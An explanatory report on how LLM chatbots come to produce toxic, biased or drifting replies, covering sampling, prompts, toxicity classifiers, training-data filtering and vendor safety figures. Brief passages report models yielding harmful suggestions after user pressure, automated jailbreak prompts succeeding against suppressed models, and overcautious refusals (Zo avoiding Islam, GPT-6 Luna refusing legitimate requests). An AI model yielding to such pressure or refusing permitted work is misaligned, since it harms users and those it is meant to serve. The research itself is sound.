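# Conversational drift and toxic or biased replies in LLM chatbots, and how far example dialogues in the prompt can steer them

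## How does a language model produce a chatbot's reply, and what can a designer set?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and estimates what text is likely to follow. In a chatbot, software sends the model the user's message along with instructions from the designer, then shows the user the model's continuation. The designer can write those instructions in ordinary English, without programming, which is a large part of the appeal.

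Two problems are common enough to worry chatbot designers. Replies can reproduce insults and stereotypes from the vast amount of human writing the model learned from. Conversations can also drift, so that a bot for sleep advice ends up giving relationship advice or loses the gentle tone its designer wanted. Designers commonly address both problems by adding firmer instructions to the start of the prompt, often with a sample exchange or two showing how the bot should answer. How well this can work depends on how the model produces a reply.

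### Predicting the next token

Language models handle text in tokens, each roughly the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Pre-training, the first stage of training, runs the model through billions of tokens of existing writing and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability it assigns to the token that actually came next. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, trained on 300 billion tokens of web pages, books, news and code. The paper defines the probability of a whole text as the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it.

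That objective doesn't treat conversation differently from other text, and a base model, which has had only pre-training, is poor at conversation. Rae and colleagues gave Gopher only the question "What am I thinking?" three times. It produced a first-person story about lying awake on a Friday night, something like a blog post about films to see after the Golden Globes, and a list of further questions about where life was heading. Each is text that could plausibly follow the question on a web page.

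Post-training closes most of that gap. Developers train the base model further, on chosen dialogues and on human or automated judgements of which replies are better, until a helpful answer becomes the likely continuation of a question. Today's commercial assistants are all trained this way. But extra training does not automatically beat a good prompt. Rae and colleagues trained a second version of Gopher on about 5 billion tokens of interview-style dialogue from the web, and across 1,400 ratings people showed no preference for it over the original model with a prompt. This is weak evidence about modern assistants, because that training did not use preference judgements.

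### One text that keeps growing

A model's weights stay fixed while it chats. It appears to remember the conversation because, before each reply, the software combines the designer's text and everything the two sides have written into a single text, the context, which the model uses to generate its reply. The sleep chatbot in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Power Chatbots for Collecting User Self-Reported Data* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2023) worked this way. The designer's instructions at the top of the context, which users normally do not see, are called the system prompt. A sample exchange in the prompt is called an example dialogue.

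Take a sleep coach with two lines of instruction and one example dialogue. The user has written once, the coach has answered, and the user has written again. The model now receives exactly this:

> You are a sleep coach for adults. Ask one short question at a time, and never call the user lazy. Here is a sample conversation. The user writes: I slept until noon again. The coach writes: That happens after a short night. When did you get into bed? Here is the live conversation. The user writes: I was up until three. The coach writes: That is a late one. What kept you awake? The user writes: My phone, mostly. I'm hopeless. The coach writes:

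The text ends at the colon, and the model continues it. The sample conversation never took place, but apart from one introductory sentence it looks just like the live one. Commercial assistants arrange the text the same way, except that they use special markers where this example has "The user writes", and post-training gives those markers some influence on what the model writes.

In symbols, the model defines

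p(reply | instructions, example dialogues, conversation so far)

where the vertical bar means "given". The reply's probability is again a product over its tokens, each one conditional on the whole context and on the part of the reply already written. So an unlucky early word matters: once the coach has written "Honestly, you're just", the unkind endings are much closer than they were.

The designer fully controls the instructions and the example dialogues, but not the conversation so far, which consists of the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. The conversation also grows, so after fifty turns the designer's few lines are followed by several pages of text the designer didn't write.

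The designer's software can sometimes quietly rewrite earlier parts of the conversation, but suppliers are starting to restrict this. In *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic describes a check on the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message, and tells developers to keep the conversation append-only. A developer who wants to change the instructions midway should add a new system message instead of editing the old one.

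### Choosing among the likely tokens

At each step, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, called sampling, then picks one token at random, roughly in proportion to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

Temperature is the best-known control over sampling. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A low temperature favours the front-runner, and a high one gives outsiders a better chance. Nucleus sampling is another control: it keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach some total, such as 0.8, and discards the rest. Suppose the coach has written "you're just" and only three words are in the running, with invented probabilities:

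| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Nucleus sampling at 0.8, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tired | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| human | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| lazy | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0 |

Nucleus sampling removes "lazy" here only because it is the least likely word. It would keep the word in a conversation where "lazy" was the second most likely.

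Designers have less access to these settings than they used to. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and both of the usual cut-off settings. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers, cautions that the available parameters differ by model, particularly for newer reasoning models. Users in the OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* report that one small GPT-5 model accepts only the default temperature of 1, while a chat version accepts other values. OpenAI's reasoning models do offer an effort setting, which guides how much the model works through a problem before it answers. For many designers, then, the prompt is the main control left.

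### A chatbot made from a prompt alone

Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, which several later experiments used, shows what a prompt can do without any change to the model's weights. Rae and colleagues put about 800 tokens of text before every conversation with the base model, Gopher, which could process 2,048 tokens at once, including the prompt.

The text opens by describing a conversation between a user and Gopher, a "highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI assistant" that is respectful, polite and inclusive and always tells the truth. Thirteen exchanges follow, with both sides written by hand. In them, Gopher names the American president but declines to compare him with his predecessor. It says it is a genius when the user asks how clever it is, and it asks the user to try again after receiving a string of random letters. It completes "man is to doctor as woman is to" with "doctor", and it refers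 a user with a tingling leg to a real doctor.

Some of the example dialogue is fictional. In it, Gopher says it "was trained not to have opinions" on politics, but it had no such training. The prompt includes this line because a character who talks like that is likely to keep declining political questions.

To get a reply, the software adds the user's message and a label for Gopher's turn to the prompt, then samples with the nucleus setting at 0.8. A base model doesn't stop at the end of the reply and will go on to write the user's next message, so the software cuts the text off at the label that opens a user's turn, or at a maximum length.

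### Toxic, biased, or off course

A toxic reply is rude, hateful, threatening or demeaning, as judged by people or a classifier. A biased reply treats or describes people differently because of the group they belong to. It can still be polite, for example if the sleep coach tells tired mothers to adjust their expectations but tells tired fathers to see a specialist.

Bias of that kind may not show in any single reply. Rae and colleagues call it distributional bias. Their example is the sentence "The woman is a nurse", which is harmless on its own but a problem if the model keeps assigning women certain jobs. Measuring this bias takes many samples and careful wording. In their tests, changing "was" to "is" in the test sentence could alter the measured bias.

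Conversational drift is the movement of a chatbot's replies, over several turns, away from the role, topic or tone the designer set. It can be harmless. For example, a user tells a sleep-coach chatbot about the film that kept him up, the chatbot asks about the ending, and ten turns later they are discussing directors. The chatbot is no longer acting as a sleep coach, but the user has enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot can also insult someone in its first reply, before any drift can occur. A measure that detects one of these failures can easily miss the other.

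### How software scores toxicity, and where the scores mislead

Reading thousands of replies is slow and unpleasant, so researchers mostly use a toxicity classifier, a program that scores how likely a text is to be judged toxic. The standard one has been Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017 and offered free. In *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*, Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to make someone leave a discussion. A researcher submits a short text and receives a score between 0 and 1, with separate scores available for attributes such as insult, threat and identity attack.

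The usual test feeds a model the opening of a sentence from the web, collects 25 continuations, and counts a continuation as toxic if it scores above 0.5. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, set out three ways of summarising the results:

- Toxic fraction is the share of all continuations that count as toxic.
- Toxicity probability is the chance that at least one of the 25 does.
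- Expected maximum toxicity is the worst score among the 25, averaged over the openings.

Toxic fraction and toxicity probability can make the same model look very different. If 2 continuations in 100 are toxic, independently of one another, the toxic fraction is 2%, but the toxicity probability (the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic) is about 40%.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) argue that a Perspective score corresponds to neither severity nor agreement among annotators, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that eight readers in ten would object. They also point out that Perspective scores a text in isolation, without the speaker, the target or the preceding conversation. This is a serious gap for chatbots, because whether a reply like "I couldn't agree more" is toxic depends on the message before it. Perspective also ignores everything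 after the first 501 characters, which may be most of a long chatbot reply.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give a sharper example of missing context. A 13-year-old could receive the message "don't tell your mum about our chats" from an unknown adult, or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A classifier that sees only the words must give both messages the same score.

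Classifiers also rely on surface features, which can disadvantage some groups of people. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five sets of annotated tweets, and all five flagged African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates than Standard American English. Hartmann and colleagues report that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's own early evaluations. Sabadin and colleagues cite a test in which four systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences containing slurs that communities had reclaimed, but classified harmless swearing almost perfectly. Classifiers also tend to miss hateful remarks that contain no marked words.

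Perspective's scores for the same text can change over time because Jigsaw has retrained the classifier, often without announcing it. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a dataset that its makers had scored by September 2020, and the number of prompts that counted as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They also rescored the outputs of 37 models on a public leaderboard, and one OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd even though the model had not changed.

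Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. The replacements also have problems. Hartmann and colleagues note that Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, and that OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service without changing the name. Newer "guard" models let the user supply a definition of harm, which helps with context but means that two studies may be measuring different things. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, including two current guard models, in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 system-language combinations, the system did worse than an individual native speaker.

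Toxicity scores are still useful. A comparison between two chatbots is fairly reliable if the same classifier scores both on the same day and they write in similar dialects and about similar people. A claim that a model is "3% toxic", with no comparison, is much less reliable.

### Changing the odds and forbidding a string

A better prompt makes some replies more likely and others less likely, but it cannot make any reply impossible. The last step of the model's calculation gives every token a probability above zero, whatever the context. Suppose a careful prompt cuts the share of the coach's replies containing "lazy" from 5% to 0.5%. Over 200 independent replies, there is still a 63% chance that the word appears at least once.

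Dialogue-Prompted Gopher behaved accordingly. When one user asked how to make someone's life hell, the bot suggested that he get some help. In another conversation, the bot mildly disapproved of the same question, but gave two suggestions after the user said it was fine just this once. Rae and colleagues also describe replies to an automated attack in which the bot said it was ignoring the request to avoid politics and religion, and then ignored it.

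To forbid a string, a designer needs a rule outside the model. Software can set a token's probability to zero before sampling, or discard any finished reply that contains "lazy". The rule that ends Gopher's reply at the user's label also runs outside the model, and it works every time the label appears. But these rules match strings rather than meaning, so a filter for "lazy" will let through "you just can't be bothered".

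## How do toxic and biased phrases get from training data into replies?

Most of a chatbot's insults and stereotypes come from pre-training, when the model learns from far more text than anyone could check by hand. The evidence for this is good, partly because researchers have changed the training text and measured how the output changed. Nearly all of these experiments use base models, some of them small and old, so their toxicity rates don't describe today's assistants, although every assistant starts out as a base model.

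### What the training text contains

In the founding study, *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) used Perspective API to score the toxicity of two collections of about 8 million web documents each: the text OpenAI had used to train GPT-2, and OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. Both consist of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The study counted 4.3% of GPT-2's documents as toxic, against 2.1% of OpenWebText's, at the usual threshold of 0.5. GPT-2's share was higher even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive Reddit communities.

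Some of this text came from documents shared in communities that Reddit quarantined or banned. GPT-2's training text included at least 40,000 documents shared on r/The_Donald (quarantined) and 4,000 shared on r/WhiteRights (banned). Articles from news sites with poor records for accuracy were also more likely to be toxic than those from more reliable sites.

Toxic phrases come from books as well as forums. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that books were the most toxic category in the Pile, a collection drawn from 22 sources. They then trained a series of models with 1.5 billion weights, leaving out one category each time. Removing books, about 7% of the text, lowered the combined score for toxic output by 6.2 points. Removing social media, only about 1% of the text, raised it by 0.4 points, and removing Wikipedia raised it by 4.2. The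 result for books is plausible because novels contain insults spoken by villains, and a classifier scores these like any other insult.

Some bias comes from who wrote the text. Gehman and colleagues point out that choosing pages by their popularity on Reddit favours the language and views of Reddit's users, who skew male. Other groups hardly appear in such data. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) cite an estimate that African American English makes up 0.07% of the documents in C4, a widely used scrape of the web. Their model, trained on C4, predicted tweets in that dialect markedly less well than tweets in White-aligned English.

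### Why training makes the phrasing probable

At each token of the training text, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is called the loss, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text.

Suppose an expletive follows "he is so full of" one time in ten in the training text. A model that gives the expletive a probability of 10% has an average loss of about 0.33 at that point, if all other continuations are grouped together. A more polite model that gives it 1% has a loss of about 0.47. Training will push the more polite model's probability up towards 10%.

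Distributional bias gets into replies the same way. If "she" appears with "nurse" more often than "he" does, a model that reproduces the imbalance has a lower loss. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) note in *The Cringe Loss* that standard training treats all its text as positive examples. The model therefore learns to imitate vile forum posts as well as good encyclopedia articles.

The chance of a toxic reply depends on how often toxic phrases appear in similar contexts in the training data. A toxic share of 2% across a whole collection is a poor guide to what follows a given opening. An insult is unlikely after "The committee approved" and much more likely after "full of".

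### From an innocuous opening to an insult

Gehman and colleagues took 25,000 OpenWebText sentences from each of four toxicity bands and cut every sentence in half. The first halves became the openings for what is now the usual toxicity test, in which a model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each opening. Perspective scored 77,272 of the openings as non-toxic. The five models they compared, which included GPT-2 and GPT-3, had a 44% to 60% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 after a non-toxic opening, and an 82% to 90% chance after a toxic one.

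GPT-2 had a 48% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If every opening carried the same risk, about 2.6% of its continuations would be toxic. The risk varied between openings, so the true average must be somewhat higher.

The non-toxic openings were also not a fair sample of polite conversation. By design, half of the full sentences scored as toxic, but only 21,744 of the openings did. At least a third of the "non-toxic" openings must therefore come from sentences that scored as toxic overall. This makes the study a good test of whether a model will complete such a sentence toxically, as its author did, but a poor estimate of how often a polite user will be insulted.

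For 1,225 of the openings, each of the five models produced at least one continuation that scored 0.9 or more. Many of these openings were toxic themselves, but the harmless-looking ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". A risky opening can also look entirely ordinary, like "I swear, I just don't know if", an example from *Real Toxicity Prompts*, the Allen Institute for AI's interactive page about the study.

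A model called CTRL takes a code at the start of its prompt that selects a style of text, such as web pages or Wikipedia, but the code had less influence on toxicity once other text came after it. With no other text to continue, CTRL's output was clearly less toxic under the Wikipedia code than under the web code. When it had to continue openings from the web, the Wikipedia code reduced the chance of a toxic continuation only from 50% to 44%.

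Gehman and colleagues then tried several ways of steering GPT-2 away from toxic text. The table gives the chance of at least one toxic continuation.

| Method | After a non-toxic opening | After a toxic opening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 88% |
| More training on non-toxic documents | 23% | 59% |
| More training on toxic documents | 77% | 96% |
| More training with "toxic" and "non-toxic" labels | 44% | 84% |
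| Raising the probability of non-toxic words | 39% | 80% |
| Banning a list of offensive words | 43% | 81% |
| Adjusting the network's internal state with a classifier (PPLM) | 17% | 49% |

The two rows on toxic and non-toxic documents are the clearest evidence that toxic output comes from the training text, since the model and the method were the same and only the documents differed. The word ban did little because a model can write cruel text with ordinary words. PPLM had the best scores but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. The researchers therefore ran it on a tenth of the openings and drew 10 continuations for each instead of 25, which may make its scores look better than they would in the full test.

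### Agreeing and retaliating

In a chatbot, the user's message is the opening text that the model continues. Adolphs and colleagues say that people online very often answer one toxic remark with another, but they treat this as common knowledge and do not count cases. A model trained on such exchanges learns that a hostile message usually gets agreement or a counter-insult.

BlenderBot, a chatbot with 400 million weights, was pre-trained on Reddit discussions. When it was tested on toxic comments from Wikipedia, a classifier judged only 59.4% of its replies safe. When one message hoped that some people would die, BlenderBot replied that it wanted "to see them go out with a bang". It answered an obscene remark with "I don't know why you're getting downvoted" and added that it had been about to say the same thing. The conversation had no votes, but the phrase is common on Reddit, and BlenderBot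 had learned the agreement along with the wording.

Adolphs and colleagues addressed the problem by giving training a way to use bad examples. For each token of an unwanted reply, their method picks an alternative from the model's own leading candidates and adds a penalty of

log(1 + exp(s⁻ − s⁺))

where s⁻ is the model's score for the unwanted token and s⁺ its score for the alternative. The penalty shrinks as the alternative moves ahead. One round of this training raised the share of safe replies to 94.5%. Further training, in which a classifier labelled the model's own replies as good or bad, raised it to 99.9%.

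The same classifier produced the final score, so 99.9% is probably too high, but a separate check with Perspective also showed a large improvement. The model's replies in ordinary conversation matched human replies about as well as before. Some of its safe replies are a little strange. It answered the same obscene remark with an apology, followed by "Do you have any pets? I have a cat."

### Copying and recombining

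Models can also repeat their training text word for word. To measure this in Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, researchers had another language model write about 500,000 questions for it. They found that 1,709 replies, or about one in 290, contained 13 consecutive words that also appeared in Gopher's training text.

Gopher copied even passages that were rare in its training text. In 821 cases, the 13 copied words appeared there exactly once. Some copying was reasonable, since 106 of the replies answered a request for a quotation. In one of the odder cases, the bot presented a list of favourite books from somebody's blog as its own.

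The 13-word test misses copied insults shorter than 13 words, such as "you're an idiot", so the figure is a poor guide to how much toxic phrasing comes from the training text. Looking up individual phrases can reveal more. Dialogue-Prompted Gopher told several versions of a joke about a dyslexic man walking into a bra, and that joke appears 546 times in its training text.

Other replies can arise without a single source in the training data. When a user asked the bot what it loved about them, it said they were friendly and, unlike some humans, not an idiot. It could have combined thousands of harmless compliments and ordinary insults to produce that reply. A developer can delete a joke from the training text, but deleting every passage that helps a model use the word "idiot" would also remove a lot of other material.

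### What filtering achieves, and what it costs

Welbl and colleagues tested filtering toxic documents out of the training data. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, then trained it again from scratch on three versions of C4 from which they had removed documents above a certain Perspective toxicity score. They prompted the models with Gehman's openings and generated 25 continuations per opening.

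| Documents removed | Share of C4 left | Toxic continuation after a non-toxic opening | Toxic continuation after a toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Filtering clearly reduces toxic output, and human raters also found less of it. But the returns diminish, and discarding more than three-quarters of the documents still left a 17% chance of a toxic continuation after a non-toxic opening. Even before filtering, only 0.6% of C4's documents were toxic, against 4.3% of GPT-2's training text, yet the C4 model's 44% is barely better than GPT-2's 48%. This comparison is rough because the two models differ in other ways, but removing most of the openly toxic documents seems to help surprisingly little once an opening points towards an insult.

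Some of the remaining toxicity may be measurement error. After strong toxicity reduction, human raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

The same weakness affects the training text, because a filter that relies on Perspective removes text that Perspective wrongly flags. The strictest filter left Welbl and colleagues with a model that predicted text about as well as an unfiltered one a third of its size. Filtering also worsened predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models predicted text about female actors less well than text about male actors. Of the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the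 unfiltered model had predicted better than text about European Americans. Predictions also worsened more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English.

None of this was obvious from samples of the output. Raters saw almost no difference in how grammatical or comprehensible the filtered models' continuations were. A developer who reads a few dozen replies in standard English could easily conclude that the filter had done no harm.

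Methods applied after pre-training have the same problem. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four of them on GPT-2 and compared the models' perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, but by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. With the strongest setting of GeDi, which uses a second language model to favour non-toxic tokens, it was almost 400 times as high.

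Xu and colleagues trace this to the labelled comments that all four methods learn from. Annotators who don't know African American English often misjudge it as toxic. Much online abuse is also aimed at minorities, so the names of those groups appear in toxic comments unusually often, and a classifier learns to associate the names themselves with toxicity. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a group in order to avoid offence is offensive in a different way. Xu and colleagues give the example of Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

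Filtering can also reduce a model's general ability. When Longpre and colleagues removed the most toxic 39% of C4, their models became worse at recognising toxic text and scored 2.7% lower on average at answering questions on other subjects. These losses remained even though they trained every model further on each task before testing it. Having less training text may explain some of the drop, but probably not all of it, because removing the *least* toxic 8% of documents raised the average by 1.7%.

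They also found that a common quality filter, which keeps pages resembling Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites, increased toxic output. Developers often apply quality and toxicity filters together, and on this evidence their effects on toxic output partly cancel out.

### Leaving some toxic text in

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that filtering is the wrong goal if a model will get further training or instructions. They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of C4 and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25% across models.

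The base models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose, at least up to 20%. On openings from Gehman's collection, the average toxicity score was 31 out of 100 with C4 alone and 46 with 10% 4chan text. When the researchers added an instruction to the prompt to keep all outputs "respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content", the C4-only model stayed at 31, while the 4chan model fell to 25.

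A plausible explanation for this result is that an instruction to avoid toxic text has more effect on a model that can recognize such text, and a model that has read very little of it is worse at recognizing it. On a second set of openings, many of them hostile to particular groups, the clean model did respond to the instruction, but less than the 4chan model did.

Preference training, a standard part of post-training, showed a similar pattern. After this training, the average toxicity score on Gehman's openings was 30 for the clean model and 13 for the model trained with 10% 4chan text. After ordinary further training on chosen examples, the scores were much closer, at 28 and 26.

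These models are tiny by current standards and were trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens, so the best share of toxic text for a large assistant could be quite different. Even in these models, the benefit peaked at around 10% and then declined under the experiment's main method. The results are still a good reason to doubt that the cleanest training text always produces the best-behaved chatbot.

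A developer can label toxic text instead of removing it, by attaching a toxicity score to each passage before training and asking for a score of zero when the model is in use. Li and colleagues tested a version of this, which cut the average from 41 to 22 on the hostile openings but only from 31 to 28 on Gehman's openings. The labels in Gehman's own comparison had a similarly small effect.

### Where toxicity sits in the network

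If developers could find the part of a network that produces insults, they might be able to switch it off. Li and colleagues looked for it in the model's attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each of their models has 384 heads, 16 in each of 24 layers. They ran 8,960 texts that people had labelled as toxic or harmless through a model and trained a simple classifier on each head's recorded activity. If a head's classifier can separate toxic texts from harmless ones, that head carries information about toxicity.

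Some heads carried much more information about toxicity than others, and the model trained with 25% 4chan text had more of these heads than the clean one. The average difference in accuracy was only about one percentage point. A classifier of this kind shows where this information is present, which may not be where the model uses it.

So the researchers also shifted the activity of the 30 best heads away from the direction associated with toxic text while the model was writing. Toxicity fell, so those heads, or whatever depends on them, influence what the model writes. But fluency also fell. The table shows average toxicity on Gehman's openings, and loss on ordinary web text as a measure of fluency.

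| Strength of the shift | Clean model: toxicity | Clean model: loss | 10% 4chan model: toxicity | 10% 4chan model: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 2.60 | 46 | 2.62 |
| Weak | 25 | 2.63 | 20 | 2.65 |
| Medium | 20 | 2.72 | 14 | 2.85 |
| Strong | 13 | 2.88 | 7 | 3.23 |

A weak shift raises perplexity only slightly, and it reduces toxicity far more in the 4chan model than in the clean one. A strong shift raises perplexity by about 32% in the clean model and 84% in the 4chan model. The 4chan model's advantage also depends on which openings are used in the test. With a medium shift, it has about the same loss as the clean model with a strong shift. On these openings, their toxicity is then nearly equal, at 14 for the 4chan model and 13 for the clean one. On the hostile openings, it is 8 for the 4chan model and 20 for the clean one.

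The likely reason for the cost is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

where v(i) is the direction that represents the concept, with length one. A value of 0 means that the concept can change without disturbing any other, and a value near 1 means that it nearly coincides with another. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a feature that was rare in the training data was more entangled than the rest, and it became less so as examples were added. If toxicity behaves the same way in a real model, removing toxic text makes the concept harder to suppress cleanly. The researchers did not measure entanglement in their language models, so that step remains a hypothesis.

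Suppression also leaves the model able to produce toxic text. Li and colleagues cite earlier work which found that preference training bypasses the mechanism behind such text without removing it, and that later training can unintentionally undo the protection. Automated prompts designed to extract harmful text succeeded against their own models about 80% of the time without the shift in activity. With the strong shift, the prompts still succeeded 46% of the time against the clean model and 38.5% against the one trained with 4chan text.

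## Do post-trained assistants still give toxic or biased replies?

Post-trained assistants still give toxic or biased replies, although openly abusive ones are now rare in ordinary use. Post-training makes a polite answer far more likely than a rude one after most messages, but it doesn't remove much of what the model learned about insults and stereotypes. Stereotypes can therefore still affect an assistant's choices even when its wording is polite, and a designer's instructions can bring the insults back.

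### How often current assistants write abuse

The most direct recent estimate is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the models in July. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with an older model, GPT-5.5, and had the new flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the last reply in each. An automated grader then checked the new replies against OpenAI's content rules. From the results, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy.

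The forecast uses data only from users who allow OpenAI to use it, and excludes conversations containing images or other media. OpenAI also acknowledges that its automated labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour. When it ran the same simulation for GPT-5.5 and compared the results with real traffic, the typical error was a factor of 1.2, with larger errors mostly in the rarer categories. The rate is an average over everything people do with ChatGPT, so a bot that handles complaints from angry customers could do much worse.

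A harassment violation can target someone other than the user. For example, an assistant that writes a cruel message for the user to send to a former friend has produced harassment, even if it was pleasant to the user.

OpenAI also runs a much harder test, built from real conversations in which its earlier models gave poor replies. Sol avoided hateful or harassing output in 98.2% of these cases, and the two smaller GPT-5.6 models avoided it in all of them. OpenAI tested the models without the separate filters it adds in its products, and warns that the scores do not represent error rates in normal use.

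Some of the apparent progress since GPT-5.1, which scored 80.8% in the same table, could come from a change in the test. In GPT-5.5's own report, OpenAI gave the model separate scores of 86.8% for hate and 82.2% for harassment. It then merged the two categories for GPT-5.6 and gave GPT-5.5 a score of 100%. The GPT-5.1 figure is still the old hate score.

The test may also be small. In an August update from OpenAI, Sol again scored 98.2%, and Luna, the smallest model, scored 96.5%. One failure in 57 conversations would produce the first score, and two would produce the second. If the test is about that size, Luna's fall from 100% amounts to two bad replies.

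OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the current flagship, does about as well as Sol or better across these safety tests. OpenAI also found Astra less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental warnings. This matters because a chatbot can get a perfect toxicity score by refusing to talk. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, scores well against attempts to make it break its rules, but OpenAI suspects this may be partly because it tends to refuse legitimate requests too.

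Anthropic's figures are less informative about toxic replies. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of single requests that break the company's usage policy, compared with 97.27% for Opus 4. This rate measures whether the model refuses many kinds of prohibited requests, so a model could score well and still be rude. Anthropic reports that the more recent Claude Opus 5 performs comparably to Opus 4.8 on prohibited requests and on bias, and refuses few harmless requests.

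All of these companies are evaluating their own models, and outside researchers cannot repeat OpenAI's simulation because it depends on private conversations. Still, the companies have far more evidence about ordinary use than anyone else, and it is reasonable to believe that a polite user of a current assistant will very rarely receive an openly abusive reply.

### Bias without rude words

Polite sentences can express contempt without using any word that a filter would flag. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) gives the example of a claim that most members of some group are poor because they don't value education.

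The DExperts method raises the probability of words that are likely according to a model trained on non-toxic comments and lowers the probability of words that are likely according to one trained on toxic comments. In a test of GPT-2 with DExperts, none of the continuations of the usual web openings scored as toxic, but 1.5% of the continuations of openings written to draw out implied hate did. The real gap is probably wider, because Perspective API did the scoring and is prone to miss implied hate.

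Companies test their models for stereotypes, and Anthropic does so with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is that nobody can know, and a model that names one of them has usually relied on a stereotype. But an assistant can learn to recognise such questions and answer them correctly while keeping the association they were meant to detect.

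Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for that association in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature*. In their main tests, they showed models short texts in African American English and in Standard American English, some of them matched in meaning, without mentioning race. They measured which adjectives the models predicted for the speaker. Linguists have long used a similar method with people, who hear the same content in two dialects and rate the speakers.

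The models included GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When the researchers asked about Black people openly, the models, especially the newer ones, gave fairly positive associations. When only the dialect indicated race, the associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded from Americans in studies going back to the 1930s.

Dialect also changed the models' hypothetical decisions. They matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In an invented criminal case where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. In an invented murder case, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of Standard American English.

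When asked about Black people, GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, described them more favorably than GPT-3 did, but its associations with African American English hardly improved. This fits how such training works. Raters can easily mark down an openly racist reply, but a rater who sees one hiring recommendation at a time can't tell that it would have been different for a speaker of another dialect.

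Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with names and group labels in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, published in *PNAS*. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words with social groups. A language model's speed reveals nothing useful here, so they gave the model a list of words and asked it to write one of two names beside each. Their score is

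bias = (share of A words given to group a) + (share of B words given to group b) − 1

where A words are those that the stereotype attaches to group a, and B words those it attaches to group b. The score is 0 if the model shows no preference and 1 if it follows the stereotype every time. Suppose a model assigns "Ben" to seven of eight office words and "Julia" to six of eight household words. Its score is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1, or 0.625.

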